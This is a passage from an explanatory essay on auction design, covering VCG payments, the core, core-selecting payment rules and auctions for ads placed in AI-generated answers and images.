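If bidder 3 had stayed away, bidders 1 and 2 would have competed with equal bids and the government would have received $2 billion instead of nothing. Because an extra bidder can lower revenue in this way, a seller has a reason to look for grounds to disqualify someone. Day and Milgrom (2007) point out in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* that sellers often can do so, because they commonly finish checking bidders' qualifications after the bids are in.

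### Collusion and false names

Losing bidders can also exploit the low prices. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each. If everyone bids truthfully, bidder 1 wins the pair and pays $1 billion. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid $2 billion, they each win a licence and pay nothing, so neither has any reason to back out of the plan.

Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy here, but that only means no bidder can gain by changing its bid alone. If bidder 2 bid $2 billion while bidder 3 bid $0.5 billion, bidder 2 would pay $1.5 billion for a licence it values at $0.5 billion.

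A single company can do the same alone. If it values each licence at $0.5 billion, it can register under two names, bid $2 billion under each, and get both licences free. Day and Milgrom note that the problem extends beyond anonymous internet auctions. In US spectrum auctions, AT&T, T-Mobile, Sprint and other large companies have at times had contracts with, or financial interests in, several bidders in the same auction.

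The low prices also discourage useful mergers. With the original values, bidders 2 and 3 pay nothing as separate companies but would pay $2 billion as one, so they would merge only if merging made the licences worth over $2 billion more to them. In the earlier sale of three identical units, VCG charges instead encouraged mergers, because two bidders could halve their total payment by merging.

### The core

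To decide when revenue is too low, Ausubel and Milgrom use a standard from game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group that includes the seller could do better by dealing among themselves. Write w(S) for the most value that the seller and a set of bidders S could create without anyone else. An efficient outcome is in the core if, for every S,

seller's income + total surplus of the bidders in S ≥ w(S).

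The spectrum example fails this test. The seller and bidder 1 could create a value of 2 by trading with each other, but they get 0 from the auction. Both would prefer to cancel the auction and trade at any price between 0 and 2.

The core requires every group of bidders to pay, in total, at least the value that everyone else loses because the group takes part. A bidder's VCG charge is the minimum this rule sets for that bidder alone. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that it is also the least the bidder could pay in any core outcome. But the outcome in which all bidders pay their VCG charges is not always in the core.

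Prices in the core can still look too low to the public. A second-price sale of one item is always in the core, because no loser offered more than the winner paid. Yet Day and Milgrom mention the political fallout in New Zealand after the government sold spectrum in second-price auctions, where the highest bid was sometimes orders of magnitude above the second.

### Why substitutes matter

The problems in the spectrum example arise because Bidder 1 has no use for one licence without the other. If it were instead willing to pay $1 billion for each licence separately, Bidders 2 and 3 would each pay $1 billion, and the government would receive $2 billion. Colluding or using false names would no longer help.

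Goods are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one never makes the bidder want less of another. When this holds for every bidder, Ausubel and Milgrom prove that

- the VCG outcome is in the core,
- an extra bidder never lowers revenue,
- losing bidders can't profit by colluding, and
- no bidder gains by using several names.

They also prove a converse. These guarantees fail for some possible values if the seller can't rule out that some bidder sees the goods as complements (worth more together) and that other bidders might value a package at the sum of its items. This is a problem because sellers allow package bids mainly when they expect some goods to be complements.

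Substitutes also keep the VCG outcome in the core when the seller can divide goods into shares, as long as bidders only buy. Rostek and Yoder (2025), in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, show that if bidders can also sell, the outcome can be outside the core even with a single good. Bidders could sell in the US auction that moved spectrum from television stations to mobile networks. Advertisers in the portfolio auction only buy, so this exception does not apply there.

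### Which portfolios are in the core

The theorems about substitutes don't apply directly to the portfolio auction, because each advertiser values all ad calls equally and offers interact only through the seller's risk. But Ausubel and Milgrom also give a condition on the total values w(S). The VCG outcome is in the core for every set of participating bidders if and only if the value a bidder adds never increases when other bidders join.

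Offers with independent results meet this condition. Each offer has its own cost of risk, so the seller is in effect dividing a single good among bidders whose extra ad calls are worth less and less. In the three-offer example, the seller and A could create 10 − 4 = 6 by themselves, but they already have 5.60 + 1.26 = 6.86. No other group can do better either.

Revenue can still be low when an outcome is in the core. When each of the three offers had a risk term (q times the variance) of 8, the seller collected only 5.03 from winning bids worth 9.13. No group of advertisers could have offered the seller a better deal, because dropping any of them would have made the portfolio much riskier.

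### Two offers that hedge each other

Offers that reduce each other's risk are complements. Suppose F is an ad for umbrellas and G an ad for sunscreen. Each is worth 10 on average for the whole day's ad calls, but F does well exactly when G does badly. Both have a risk term of 20, and the cross term (q times their covariance) is −20. A third offer, R, pays a certain 8. The seller maximizes

10f + 10g + 8r − 20(f − g)²,

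where f, g and r are the shares. With equal shares for F and G, the risk disappears, so the best division gives half to each. It has a value of 10 and no risk at all.

Without F, G would be too risky to use for more than a small part of the day, so the seller would give G 5% and R 95%, for a risk-adjusted value of 8.05. With F present, the other bidders' total value is 5, from G's half of the day. F therefore pays 8.05 − 5 = 3.05, and G pays the same amount.

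The seller receives 6.10, while the losing bidder, R, would have paid 8 for certain. The outcome is outside the core because the seller and R could both gain by trading at any price between 6.10 and 8. F adds only 0.05 to the total when R is the only other bidder, but 1.95 when G also bids. The bidders who most reduce the seller's risk can therefore also push its income below what a losing bidder offered.

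The other weaknesses carry over as well:

- If two riskless offers of 8 are the only bidders, the seller gets 8. When F joins, it gets 8.05. When G joins too, revenue drops to 6.10.
- If F and G are worth only 7 each, R wins and pays 7. But if F and G both bid 16, and the seller's risk measure stays the same, they get half each and pay 0.80 apiece for shares worth 3.50.
- An advertiser that owned both F and G would pay 8 if the seller treated it as one bidder, and 6.10 if the seller treated it as two.

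The last problem can arise without a false name. Li and colleagues treat each offer as a separate participant, so an advertiser could get the lower price by submitting two offers that hedge each other.

How badly the seller does depends on how well the offers hedge each other. The next table adds a second riskless offer of 8, so the seller could be sure of getting 8 without F and G. It measures the cost of risk at the full bids, as the portfolio objective does.

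| Correlation between F and G | Share of F and of G | Revenue | Revenue minus cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% each | 8.10 | 8.00 |
| −0.5 | 10% each | 8.10 | 7.90 |
| −0.9 | 50% each | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| −1 | 50% each | 6.10 | 6.10 |

Any negative correlation leaves this seller worse off than if F and G had not bid, but the loss is small unless the hedge is nearly perfect. Strong hedges are probably rare in advertising.

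A milder version of the same failure can occur without negative covariances. For example, three offers, J, K and L, might each be worth 10 with a risk term of 2. J and L are independent, but the seller estimates K's response rate partly from ads like J and partly from ads like L, so K has a correlation of 0.7 with each. The best division gives half to J and half to L, and each pays 4.30. The seller's revenue is 8.60, or 7.60 after subtracting the cost of risk. K would have paid up to 10 for everything, which is worth 8 to the seller after risk. J and L are complements because J adds 0.30 when K is the only other bidder and 0.70 when L also bids.

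### Core-selecting payments

The main alternative keeps the VCG allocation and raises the payments just enough to reach the core, taking the bids at face value. Marszalec (2016), in *Auctions For Complements*, gives an example with two items. One local bidder offers 48 for the first item, another offers 40 for the second, and a global bidder offers 60 for both. A seller can calculate the payments as follows:

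1. Choose the allocation with the highest total bids and work out the VCG charges. The local bidders win with a total of 88. They pay 60 − 40 = 20 and 60 − 48 = 12, or 32 in all.
2. Look for a group that would pay more. To do this, reduce each winner's bid by its current surplus and choose the best allocation again. The local bids fall to 20 and 12, so the global bidder's 60 now wins.
3. Require the local bidders to pay at least 60 together. Of all the ways to do this at the lowest total, choose the one closest to the VCG charges, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences. This splits the missing 28 equally, so the payments become 34 and 26.
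4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group would pay more. Here, one round is enough.

Economists call this version the Vickrey-nearest or quadratic rule. If the winners paid their own bids, the outcome would also be in the core and the seller would collect 88, but bidders would have a much stronger reason to bid low.

In the hedging example, F and G must together pay R's 8, so the rule charges them 4 each. An advertiser that owned both would pay 8 whether it bid under one name or two. Day and Milgrom prove that, among auctions that choose the best allocation for the reported values, the core-selecting ones are exactly those in which no bidder can use extra names to earn more than its VCG surplus.

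Day and Milgrom also argued that if a seller charges the lowest total in the core, higher bids never reduce revenue. A later reply, *Core-selecting package auctions: a comment on revenue-monotonicity* (2010), shows that this can fail with three or more goods. It holds with two goods, or when the value a bidder adds never increases as others join.

### What core payments give up

A winner's own bid now affects its price. The local bidder who offered 48 would still have won with an offer of 30, and would have paid 25 instead of 34. In the hedging example, F can raise its surplus from 1.00 to 1.46 by bidding 8 instead of 10, if its measured risk stays the same.

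Day and Milgrom show that a bidder cannot earn more than its VCG surplus by misreporting. F's VCG surplus is 1.95, so F can gain at most 0.95. Day and Milgrom also show that if a rule charges the lowest total in the core, no other core-selecting rule can reduce one bidder's largest possible gain without increasing another's. But a bidder can be sure of getting its largest possible gain only if it knows all the other bids.

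Goeree and Lien (2016) prove in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions* that if bidders don't know each other's values and the VCG outcome is sometimes outside the core, no auction can always reach the core in equilibrium. This is because no bidder ever gets more than its VCG surplus in the core, but an always-efficient auction with independent values where losers pay nothing must give each bidder its VCG surplus on average. Both can be true only if bidders get exactly their VCG surplus every time.

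An auction that selects core payments for the reported bids may miss the core for the bidders' true values. Goeree and Lien calculate the effect for two local bidders with values between 0 and 1 and a global bidder with a value between 0 and 2, all values being equally likely. Under the Vickrey-nearest rule, each local bidder bids about 0.17 below its value, or zero if its value is less than that, because it wants the local side to win but would rather the other local bidder paid. The rule achieves 98% of VCG's efficiency and 91% of its revenue, and its outcomes are on average 26% further from the core than VCG's.

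The impossibility depends on how little the seller knows, according to *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025). Suppose the government in the spectrum example knows that bidders 2 and 3 each value a licence at $1 billion or more. To work out bidder 2's charge, the government can set its value to the minimum of 1 instead of removing it. The best total is then 1 + 2 = 3, and the others get 2, so bidder 2 pays the difference of 1. Bidder 3 also pays 1. Revenue is $2 billion, which is in the core, and truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy because neither bidder's report affects the total used to calculate its own charge. The lower limit must be reliable, because if bidder 2's value were really 0.5, it would lose money by paying 1.

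### Evidence on core-selecting auctions

Governments have used core-selecting auctions for large sales. Marszalec reports that the Danish, Irish and UK spectrum auctions of 2012 all set final prices with a version of the Vickrey-nearest rule. Norway sold mobile spectrum in 2013 with a package auction in which winners paid their own bids, and London has used the same format for bus routes. These cases show that such auctions are practical, but they can't establish whether the outcomes were efficient or in the core, because bidders' true values are private.

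Marszalec's laboratory experiment compared pay-as-bid, VCG, the Vickrey-nearest rule and a similar core-selecting rule. Two local bidders with values from 0 to 100 faced a global bidder with a value from 0 to 200. Pay-as-bid raised the most revenue without reducing efficiency. Revenue did not differ statistically significantly among the other three formats. VCG was the least efficient format, although theory predicts that it would be the most efficient. Some bidders seem to have tried to collude, and bidders in all four formats often bid more than theory predicts.

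Core-selecting auctions did better in a second experiment, reported in *The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions*. Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott found that these auctions were about as efficient as VCG, raised more revenue and produced more outcomes in the core. The results held especially with independent private values, the kind of setting in which Goeree and Lien calculated that the Vickrey-nearest rule does worse than VCG. They assumed that people bid truthfully under VCG and lower their bids by the right amount under the Vickrey-nearest rule. Marszalec's bidders did neither reliably, which may be why VCG loses its predicted advantage in the laboratory.

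The outcome of a package auction with several rounds of rising prices also depends on how bidders behave. In *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding*, Kagel, Lien and Milgrom show that such an auction reaches the core if bidders bid aggressively on the packages relevant to the core and losing bidders bid up to their limits.

The Vickrey-nearest rule may not be the best core-selecting payment rule. Lubin, Bünz and Seuken (2015) found that it gives bidders large incentives to misreport and favors larger bidders. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* describes a computer search that calculated equilibrium bids for 366 rules in 31 settings and found some that outperformed the Vickrey-nearest rule on efficiency, incentives and revenue.

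### Where VCG still works well

When offers are substitutes, a seller has little to gain from replacing VCG payments. The VCG outcome is already in the core, and rules that charge the lowest total in the core produce the same payments. Bidders have less reason to bid truthfully under those rules, because truthful bidding is only sure to be a best choice if the other bidders are truthful too.

An advertiser who can use only one ad slot has no reason to want two together. In *Online Ad Auctions*, McLaughlin and Friedman (2016) compared VCG with the generalized second-price rule in a laboratory. VCG was more efficient in nearly all treatments, and the two rules raised similar revenue in most.

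Identical units are another example, if each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In Ausubel's auction for this case, bidders report how many units they want as the price rises. Whenever a bidder's rivals want fewer units than are for sale, the bidder secures the difference at the current price. In the earlier sale of three units, D wanted two and C and E wanted one each. D secures its first unit at a price of 0, because C and E want only two of the three. When the price reaches 7, E drops out, and C and D each secure a unit at that price. Each pays 7 in total, as under VCG, but neither has to reveal how much more it would have paid. Lahaie and Lubin extend this kind of auction to sales of several related items.

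### Bidders with limited budgets

A bidder who can't afford its VCG charge may do better by misreporting, even when the goods are substitutes. Ausubel and Milgrom show that budgets can cause problems even for a bidder who could afford every charge it would face. Suppose a company values two licences at $1 billion each, but the auction limits its bids to its budget of $1.2 billion. One rival bids $0.8 billion for a single licence. A second rival bids either $1.1 billion or nothing, and the company doesn't know which.

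With truthful bids and no limit, the company would pay $0.8 billion in either case, for one licence if the second rival bids and for two if it doesn't. With the limit, it can bid at most 1.2 for the pair, and its best bid for a single licence depends on the second rival:

- If the second rival bids nothing, the company should bid less than 0.4 for one licence. Otherwise, the auction will give it one licence instead of two.
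- If the second rival bids 1.1, the company should bid more than 0.8 for one licence. Otherwise, it will win nothing.

No bid is best in both cases, so the company has no dominant strategy. Ausubel's rising-price auction makes budgets easier to manage because bidders can ask for fewer units as the price rises.

In a portfolio auction, one advertiser's budget can also give the others a reason to bid untruthfully. In the earlier example with three offers worth 10, 9 and 8, A might be able to spend only $200 of the $332 it would owe. The seller could give A as many ad calls as $200 buys, 31.3% of the day's ad calls, and then price the other offers as if A had set that limit on its share. B's surplus would be 1.317 if it bid truthfully. But if B bid 10 instead of 9, A's ad calls would become more expensive and its money would run out at 29.5%. B would get some of the ad calls A could no longer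 afford, and its surplus would rise to 1.345. The gain is small, but it means truthful bidding is no longer B's best choice, even though B has no budget limit.

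## Auctions in which several advertisers shape one generated answer or image

In the auctions discussed so far, each winner gets something of its own, such as a licence, an ad slot or a share of the day's ad calls. A chatbot or image generator can instead produce a single answer or picture that several advertisers influence. No advertiser wins it outright, and there is no rejected bid to set the price. VCG charges still work in principle, because calculating them requires only the possible outcomes and their value to each bidder.

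Suppose advertiser A would pay 10 for a banner showing only its own product, and advertiser B would pay 9 for one showing only its own. A banner showing both products is worth 70% as much to each of them.

| Picture | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's product only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both products | 7 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| B's product only | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The seller shows both products. Without A, B would have received a value of 9 instead of 6.3, so A pays 2.7. Without B, A would have received 10 instead of 7, so B pays 3. Total value is a third higher than if A had won alone, but the seller collects only 5.7, compared with 9 in a second-price auction.

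### A participant for the user

If only advertisers' values counted, the answer to a user's question could turn into a sales pitch. Designers of these auctions prevent this by adding a participant who isn't an advertiser, as Li and colleagues did to deal with risk.

*Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this role to a system caption, which describes the scene the website wants, such as a person walking down a city street. The caption counts as an extra bidder whose value depends on how well the picture matches it. In the example, suppose the website values a picture with one product at 3 and a crowded picture with both at 1. The seller still shows both products, but A now pays 4.7 and B pays 5. Each pays 2 more than before because adding its product lowers the picture's value to the website by 2.

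In *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that recommends restaurants in a food court, and they add the user's satisfaction to the advertisers' values. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, Han and Dai (2026) instead let organic content, such as a Wikipedia page, compete with the ads for a place in the answer.

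The closest relative of the risk participant is in MOSAIC, an auction that Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, designed for chatbot replies. It starts from a reference model, which answers users without any sponsorship, and looks for the probabilities of different replies that maximize

expected value to advertisers − τ × divergence from the reference model.

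The divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The setting τ has the same role here as q had for risk, so a higher τ keeps replies closer to the unsponsored ones.

Once the outcome is fixed, this divergence and a picture's match with the system caption do not depend on anyone's bid, unlike the variance of a pay-per-click offer.

### Sampling pictures and keeping the best

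A seller can't compare every possible picture, so Sun and colleagues search by sampling. Each advertiser supplies a public caption, such as "Nike shoes", and bids an amount per unit of alignment. Alignment is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the picture matches the caption, which an existing AI model called CLIP calculates. The auction then works as follows:

1. The seller combines the captions into instructions for an image generator, giving more influence to higher bids.
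2. The generator produces k different pictures.
3. The seller multiplies each bid by the matching alignment score, adds up the results for each picture, and shows the picture with the highest total.

When two advertisers bid the same amount, the generator follows a prompt that names both products. If one bid is higher, the generator also gives a weight of (b₁ − b₂)/(b₁ + b₂) to a prompt that names only the higher bidder's product, where b₁ is the higher bid and b₂ the lower. This weight is about 5% at bids of 10 and 9 and one third at bids of 10 and 5. Sun and colleagues first tried mixing two single-product prompts, but the products faded into each other.

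The comparison auction has a single winner. It generates k pictures from each advertiser's caption alone, keeps the best one for each advertiser, and shows whichever of these has the highest total. It therefore generates more pictures than the joint auction, but none of them is meant to show several products.

| Advertisers | Scenarios | Largest average gain in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two, different products | 200 | 15.4% |
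| Five, different products | 85 | 23.0% |
| Two, direct competitors | 20 | 3% |

For different products, the gains from sharing a picture were largest when all the bids were equal, and shrank as one bidder came to dominate. Direct competitors, such as Starbucks and Dunkin, gained little. Even the 3% gain may be an overestimate, because the score credits Starbucks for a recognizable cup without subtracting anything for the Dunkin cup beside it. Sun and colleagues suggest that advertisers could ask in their captions not to appear with competitors.

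With up to ten advertisers, the auction achieved at least 90% as much improvement with five pictures as with twenty. But all these gains are measured in CLIP scores, and the auction also uses CLIP to choose the picture, so they don't show how much more real advertisers would pay.

### Why an approximate search weakens the guarantee

Nisan and Ronen studied VCG payments when the seller's search can miss the best outcome. A bidder's surplus still changes one for one with the total value of the chosen outcome, so the bidder has a reason to lie whenever a false report would lead the search to a better one.

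In the example with A and B, without the website's own preferences, the seller's search might be so crude that it considers the picture with both products only when the bids are equal. If both bid honestly, the seller chooses between the two single-product pictures and shows A's. A pays 9 and has a surplus of 1. If A bids 9 instead of 10, the bids are equal and the seller finds the joint picture. A then gets a value of 7, pays 9 − 6.3 = 2.7, and has a surplus of 4.3.

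A's lie also raises the total value from 10 to 13.3. A's gain of 3.3 is exactly the value the search missed. In general, a bidder can't gain more from lying than the difference between the best possible total and the total the seller finds when the bidder is honest. A better search therefore limits the incentive to lie, even if it isn't perfect.

One way to restore the full guarantee is to fix a list of outcomes before seeing the bids, then choose the best outcome on the list. Nisan and Ronen call this list the range, and show that a truthful auction with VCG payments essentially has to optimize perfectly within one. The drawback is that the list may omit the best outcome. If it contained only the two single-product pictures, A and B would bid honestly, but the seller would never find the joint one. Nisan and Ronen also prove that any truthful package auction with VCG payments that falls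 short of full optimization must sometimes deny an item to the only bidder who wants it.

They also propose a second-chance mechanism, in which a bidder reports its real values and can suggest other inputs for the search to try. A could report 10 and ask the seller to run the search as if both bids were 9. The seller would find the joint picture and choose it after comparing it with the original result using the honest reports. A would no longer need to lie to improve the search, but it would have to know which inputs to suggest.

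In the auction by Sun and colleagues, the bids influence which pictures the generator produces, so the list of pictures isn't fixed. The seller also generates a new set of pictures to work out each charge, so the charge depends partly on luck. It can be negative, or more than the picture is worth to the advertiser, neither of which could happen with an exact search. Suppose the joint picture turns out as expected, but the pictures generated without A match B's caption only 60% as well as they could. B's best value without A is then 5.4, less than the 6.3 it gets with A, so A's charge is −0.9 and the seller pays A. Now suppose the joint picture has an alignment of only 0.4 for each product, while the run without A produces a perfect picture for B. A then pays 9 − 3.6 = 5.4 for a picture worth 4 to it.

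The auction that Liu and colleagues propose has both kinds of error. The seller searches for the best combination of strength levels, one for each restaurant, ranging from exclusion to highly promotional language. To save time, it judges many combinations by the first part of a reply and generates full replies only for the promising ones. It also repeats the search every hour or day instead of for each question. Liu and colleagues prove limits on how much a bidder can gain by lying or lose by taking part. These limits depend on the errors in the main search and in the searches that leave out each bidder in turn.

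The method reuses results from the main search to estimate what would have happened without a bidder. This saves computation, but those results depend partly on the bidder's own report, so an error in the estimate may give the bidder some influence over the part of its charge that it isn't supposed to affect.

### How much bidders gained by misreporting

Sun and colleagues tested two ways of charging for the same picture, one using Myerson's lemma and the other using Clarke's formula. Both used sampled pictures instead of exact calculations. In each test, they varied one advertiser's bid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, kept its rival's bid at 0.3, and compared the best result with that of an honest bid.

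| | Myerson payments | Clarke payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the best misreport, as a share of honest surplus | below 4% | mostly below 10% |
| Extra runs of the auction to set one price | up to 20, one for each lower bid | 1 |
| Private information the underlying theory covers | one number | a complete valuation, including the caption |

Bidders gained about ten times as much from misreporting under Clarke payments as under Myerson payments. These figures come from only two scenarios, in which the seller generated five pictures per auction and Sun and colleagues averaged five runs. They also tested Clarke payments in five scenarios, looking at individual runs instead of averages. When the seller generated 50 pictures, bidders gained less than 15% on average from the best misreport, and as little as 7% in some scenarios. Some of that gain is luck, because a bidder must bid before knowing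 which pictures the generator will produce.

Clarke payments still take much less computation, because the seller doesn't have to rerun the auction at every lower bid. On the grid used in the tests, pricing five advertisers could take 100 extra runs under Myerson's rule and five under Clarke's. A seller who has to fill a banner while the page loads might accept the weaker incentives to save time.

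Captions are the other reason to consider Clarke payments. Myerson's lemma assumes that an advertiser can misstate only its bid, but an advertiser might also submit a misleading caption, such as one requesting an oversized logo when it would be happy with a small one. Clarke's formula accounts for everything an advertiser reports about the value of each picture, so no false caption could help the advertiser if the search were exact. Sun and colleagues make this argument but didn't test it. The protection is probably weaker with sampling, because the caption also affects what the generator draws, and a false one could lead to better pictures, just as A's false bid did.

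Myerson payments work exactly only if expected alignment never falls as the bid rises, and this held only approximately in the experiments. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) addresses the same condition for text, using an estimate of how likely users are to engage with the ad in an answer. It notes that a trained model may not satisfy the condition and constructs an allocation rule that does.

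### Payments that fit the sampling rule

Soumalias and colleagues reject ordinary VCG for chatbot replies because no seller can search through every possible reply. MOSAIC keeps honesty optimal by basing the payments on the replies it actually generates. A language model first writes M candidates, and each advertiser reports what each one is worth to it. MOSAIC then chooses a reply at random, with probabilities proportional to

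wⱼ × exp(total reported value of reply j ÷ τ).

The weight wⱼ is the probability of reply j under the reference model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the candidates. It corrects for any tendency of the second model to mention brands more often. As M grows, the probabilities approach the ones that maximize MOSAIC's objective.

To see how the payments work, suppose the three pictures in the first example are now three candidate replies with equal weights, and τ is 2.

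| Reply | Value to A | Value to B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions A only | 10 | 0 | 14.7% |
| Mentions both | 7 | 6.3 | 76.4% |
| Mentions B only | 0 | 9 | 8.9% |

A's expected value is 6.82. MOSAIC charges it 2.46, which leaves an expected surplus of 4.36. B pays 2.19 and has an expected surplus of 3.42. The charges don't depend on which reply the user sees, so A pays 2.46 even if the reply mentions only B.

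Soumalias and colleagues derive these payments from a generalization of Myerson's lemma, but the calculation is the same as VCG for a smaller problem. The seller takes the candidates as given and chooses only their probabilities, treating the divergence penalty as an extra participant, and can solve this problem exactly with the formula above. This is another case of Nisan and Ronen's fixed range, so advertisers have no reason to lie even when M is small and the candidates are poor. For a given set of candidates, truthful reporting maximizes each advertiser's average surplus, provided the reported values don't affect which candidates the model writes.

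The truthfulness proof does not determine a constant in each payment. Without adjustment, every advertiser would have the same expected surplus, including one whose product was unrelated to the question. Soumalias and colleagues give the example of a VPN company taking part when someone asks how to learn music online, which would make the candidate replies worse for everyone else.

They therefore subtract an offset, equal to the surplus an advertiser would have had if it valued every candidate at zero. The surplus that remains is

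τ × log Σⱼ qⱼ × exp(rⱼ ÷ τ),

where rⱼ is the advertiser's value for reply j, and qⱼ is the probability of that reply if the advertiser had reported zero for everything. An advertiser with no interest in any of the replies now gets nothing and pays nothing. Advertisers who add more to the total keep more. The offset does the job of Clarke's choice of h, except that it sets the advertiser's report to zero instead of removing the advertiser.

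Even with the offset, an honest advertiser can expect to lose. Suppose every candidate reply promotes a company's rivals and costs that company 3. Its report leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it pays nothing but still has a surplus of −3. To guarantee that nobody loses, MOSAIC would have to compensate such companies. No fixed amount would be enough, because there is no limit to how much an advertiser might dislike the replies, and compensation that grew with the reported dislike would encourage exaggeration. Soumalias and colleagues conclude that no truthful auction that aims for the same probabilities over a fixed set of candidates can be individually rational for everyone. The households in Clarke's street lamp example had a similar problem because they also shared one outcome.

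The company isn't necessarily worse off for taking part, though. It could report zero for every reply, which would cost nothing and have the same effect as staying away. Honest reporting is at least as good as that if the candidate replies are the same whether or not the company takes part. They may differ, because MOSAIC works best when the model that writes them sees a short description of each advertiser.

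The 2024 experiments used Llama 2, which is far weaker than today's models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Across 50 questions with two advertisers each, 20 candidate answers written with advertisers' descriptions came close to the estimated ideal. The offset raised the correlation between an advertiser's surplus and its gain in value from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Choosing a set of ads for one answer

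Han and Dai avoid sampling many replies by choosing the sources first. The seller scores each ad's relevance to the question, picks one or more ads or the organic content, and has a language model write the answer from them. An ad can enter only if its bid is at least

reserve price = value of the organic content ÷ the ad's relevance.

The table compares a single-ad rule, which holds a separate auction for each sentence, with a VCG auction that chooses a set of ads for the whole answer. The results are for a question about visiting Hawaii, with five advertisers and a three-sentence answer.

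| Rule | Total value | Revenue per ad | Ads per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG over sets of ads | 5.99 | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| One ad per sentence, repeats allowed | 5.90 | 1.64 | 2.15 |
| One ad per sentence, no repeats | 5.42 | 1.63 | 1.67 |

Earlier rules that put an ad in every sentence reached a total value of at most 5.00. The VCG auction had the highest total value, but chance could explain its lead over the single-ad rule with repeats. The VCG auction also scores relevance differently, with a bonus for ads that fit well with the organic content. The difference in revenue is much clearer, at about 2.1 per answer for VCG and 3.5 for the single-ad rule with repeats (revenue per ad multiplied by the number of ads).

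The reserve prices probably explain part of this difference. In the VCG auction, the two winning ads had reserves of about 1.9 and 2.0 per click, but their average price was only about 1.6. The single-ad rule uses Myerson payments, which start at the reserve, while the VCG formula charges winners only for the harm they cause the other participants, which can be less than the reserve.

This also gives some advertisers a reason to bid more than a click is worth to them. Suppose an advertiser values a click at 1.90 and faces a reserve of 2.00. If it bids 1.90, the seller excludes it. If it bids 3.00, it might win and pay 1.60, for a profit of 0.30 per click. Han and Dai prove that honest bidding is optimal in this auction, but they assume the list of eligible ads is fixed, although an advertiser can get onto the list by raising its bid. Charging winners at least the reserve, as in the single-ad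 rule and the earlier single-item sale, would remove this incentive.

### Training a model to take bids into account

A seller can also train a language model to respond to bids directly, without a search. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The model takes the user's question, the available ads and the bids as input and writes one answer. Its training rewards answers with a high total of bids times predicted clicks and penalizes too many ads. Each answer takes a single run of the model, whereas MOSAIC has to write and score many candidates.

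The VCG-style payment for this auction can be defined in theory, but computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. Zhao and colleagues instead charge each advertiser its own bid per click. Advertisers who want to maximize surplus should bid less than a click is worth to them, especially when bidding more would bring few extra clicks. Honest bidding is optimal for software that maximizes value subject to a minimum return on spending, but the proof assumes training has produced the ideal model. In tests, higher bids reliably brought more clicks only after three rounds of training.

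In a simulation with 100 ads, LLM-Auction earned 60.3% more revenue per question than MOSAIC. It inserted fewer ads per answer (2.44 compared with 3.33), and users clicked on a larger share of them (76% compared with 55%). But the users were language models, and the simulation kept the bids fixed and counted each click at the advertiser's full bid. The higher revenue is therefore evidence that the trained model writes answers that attract more valuable clicks, but it gives little evidence about which payment rule would earn more once advertisers adjusted their bids.
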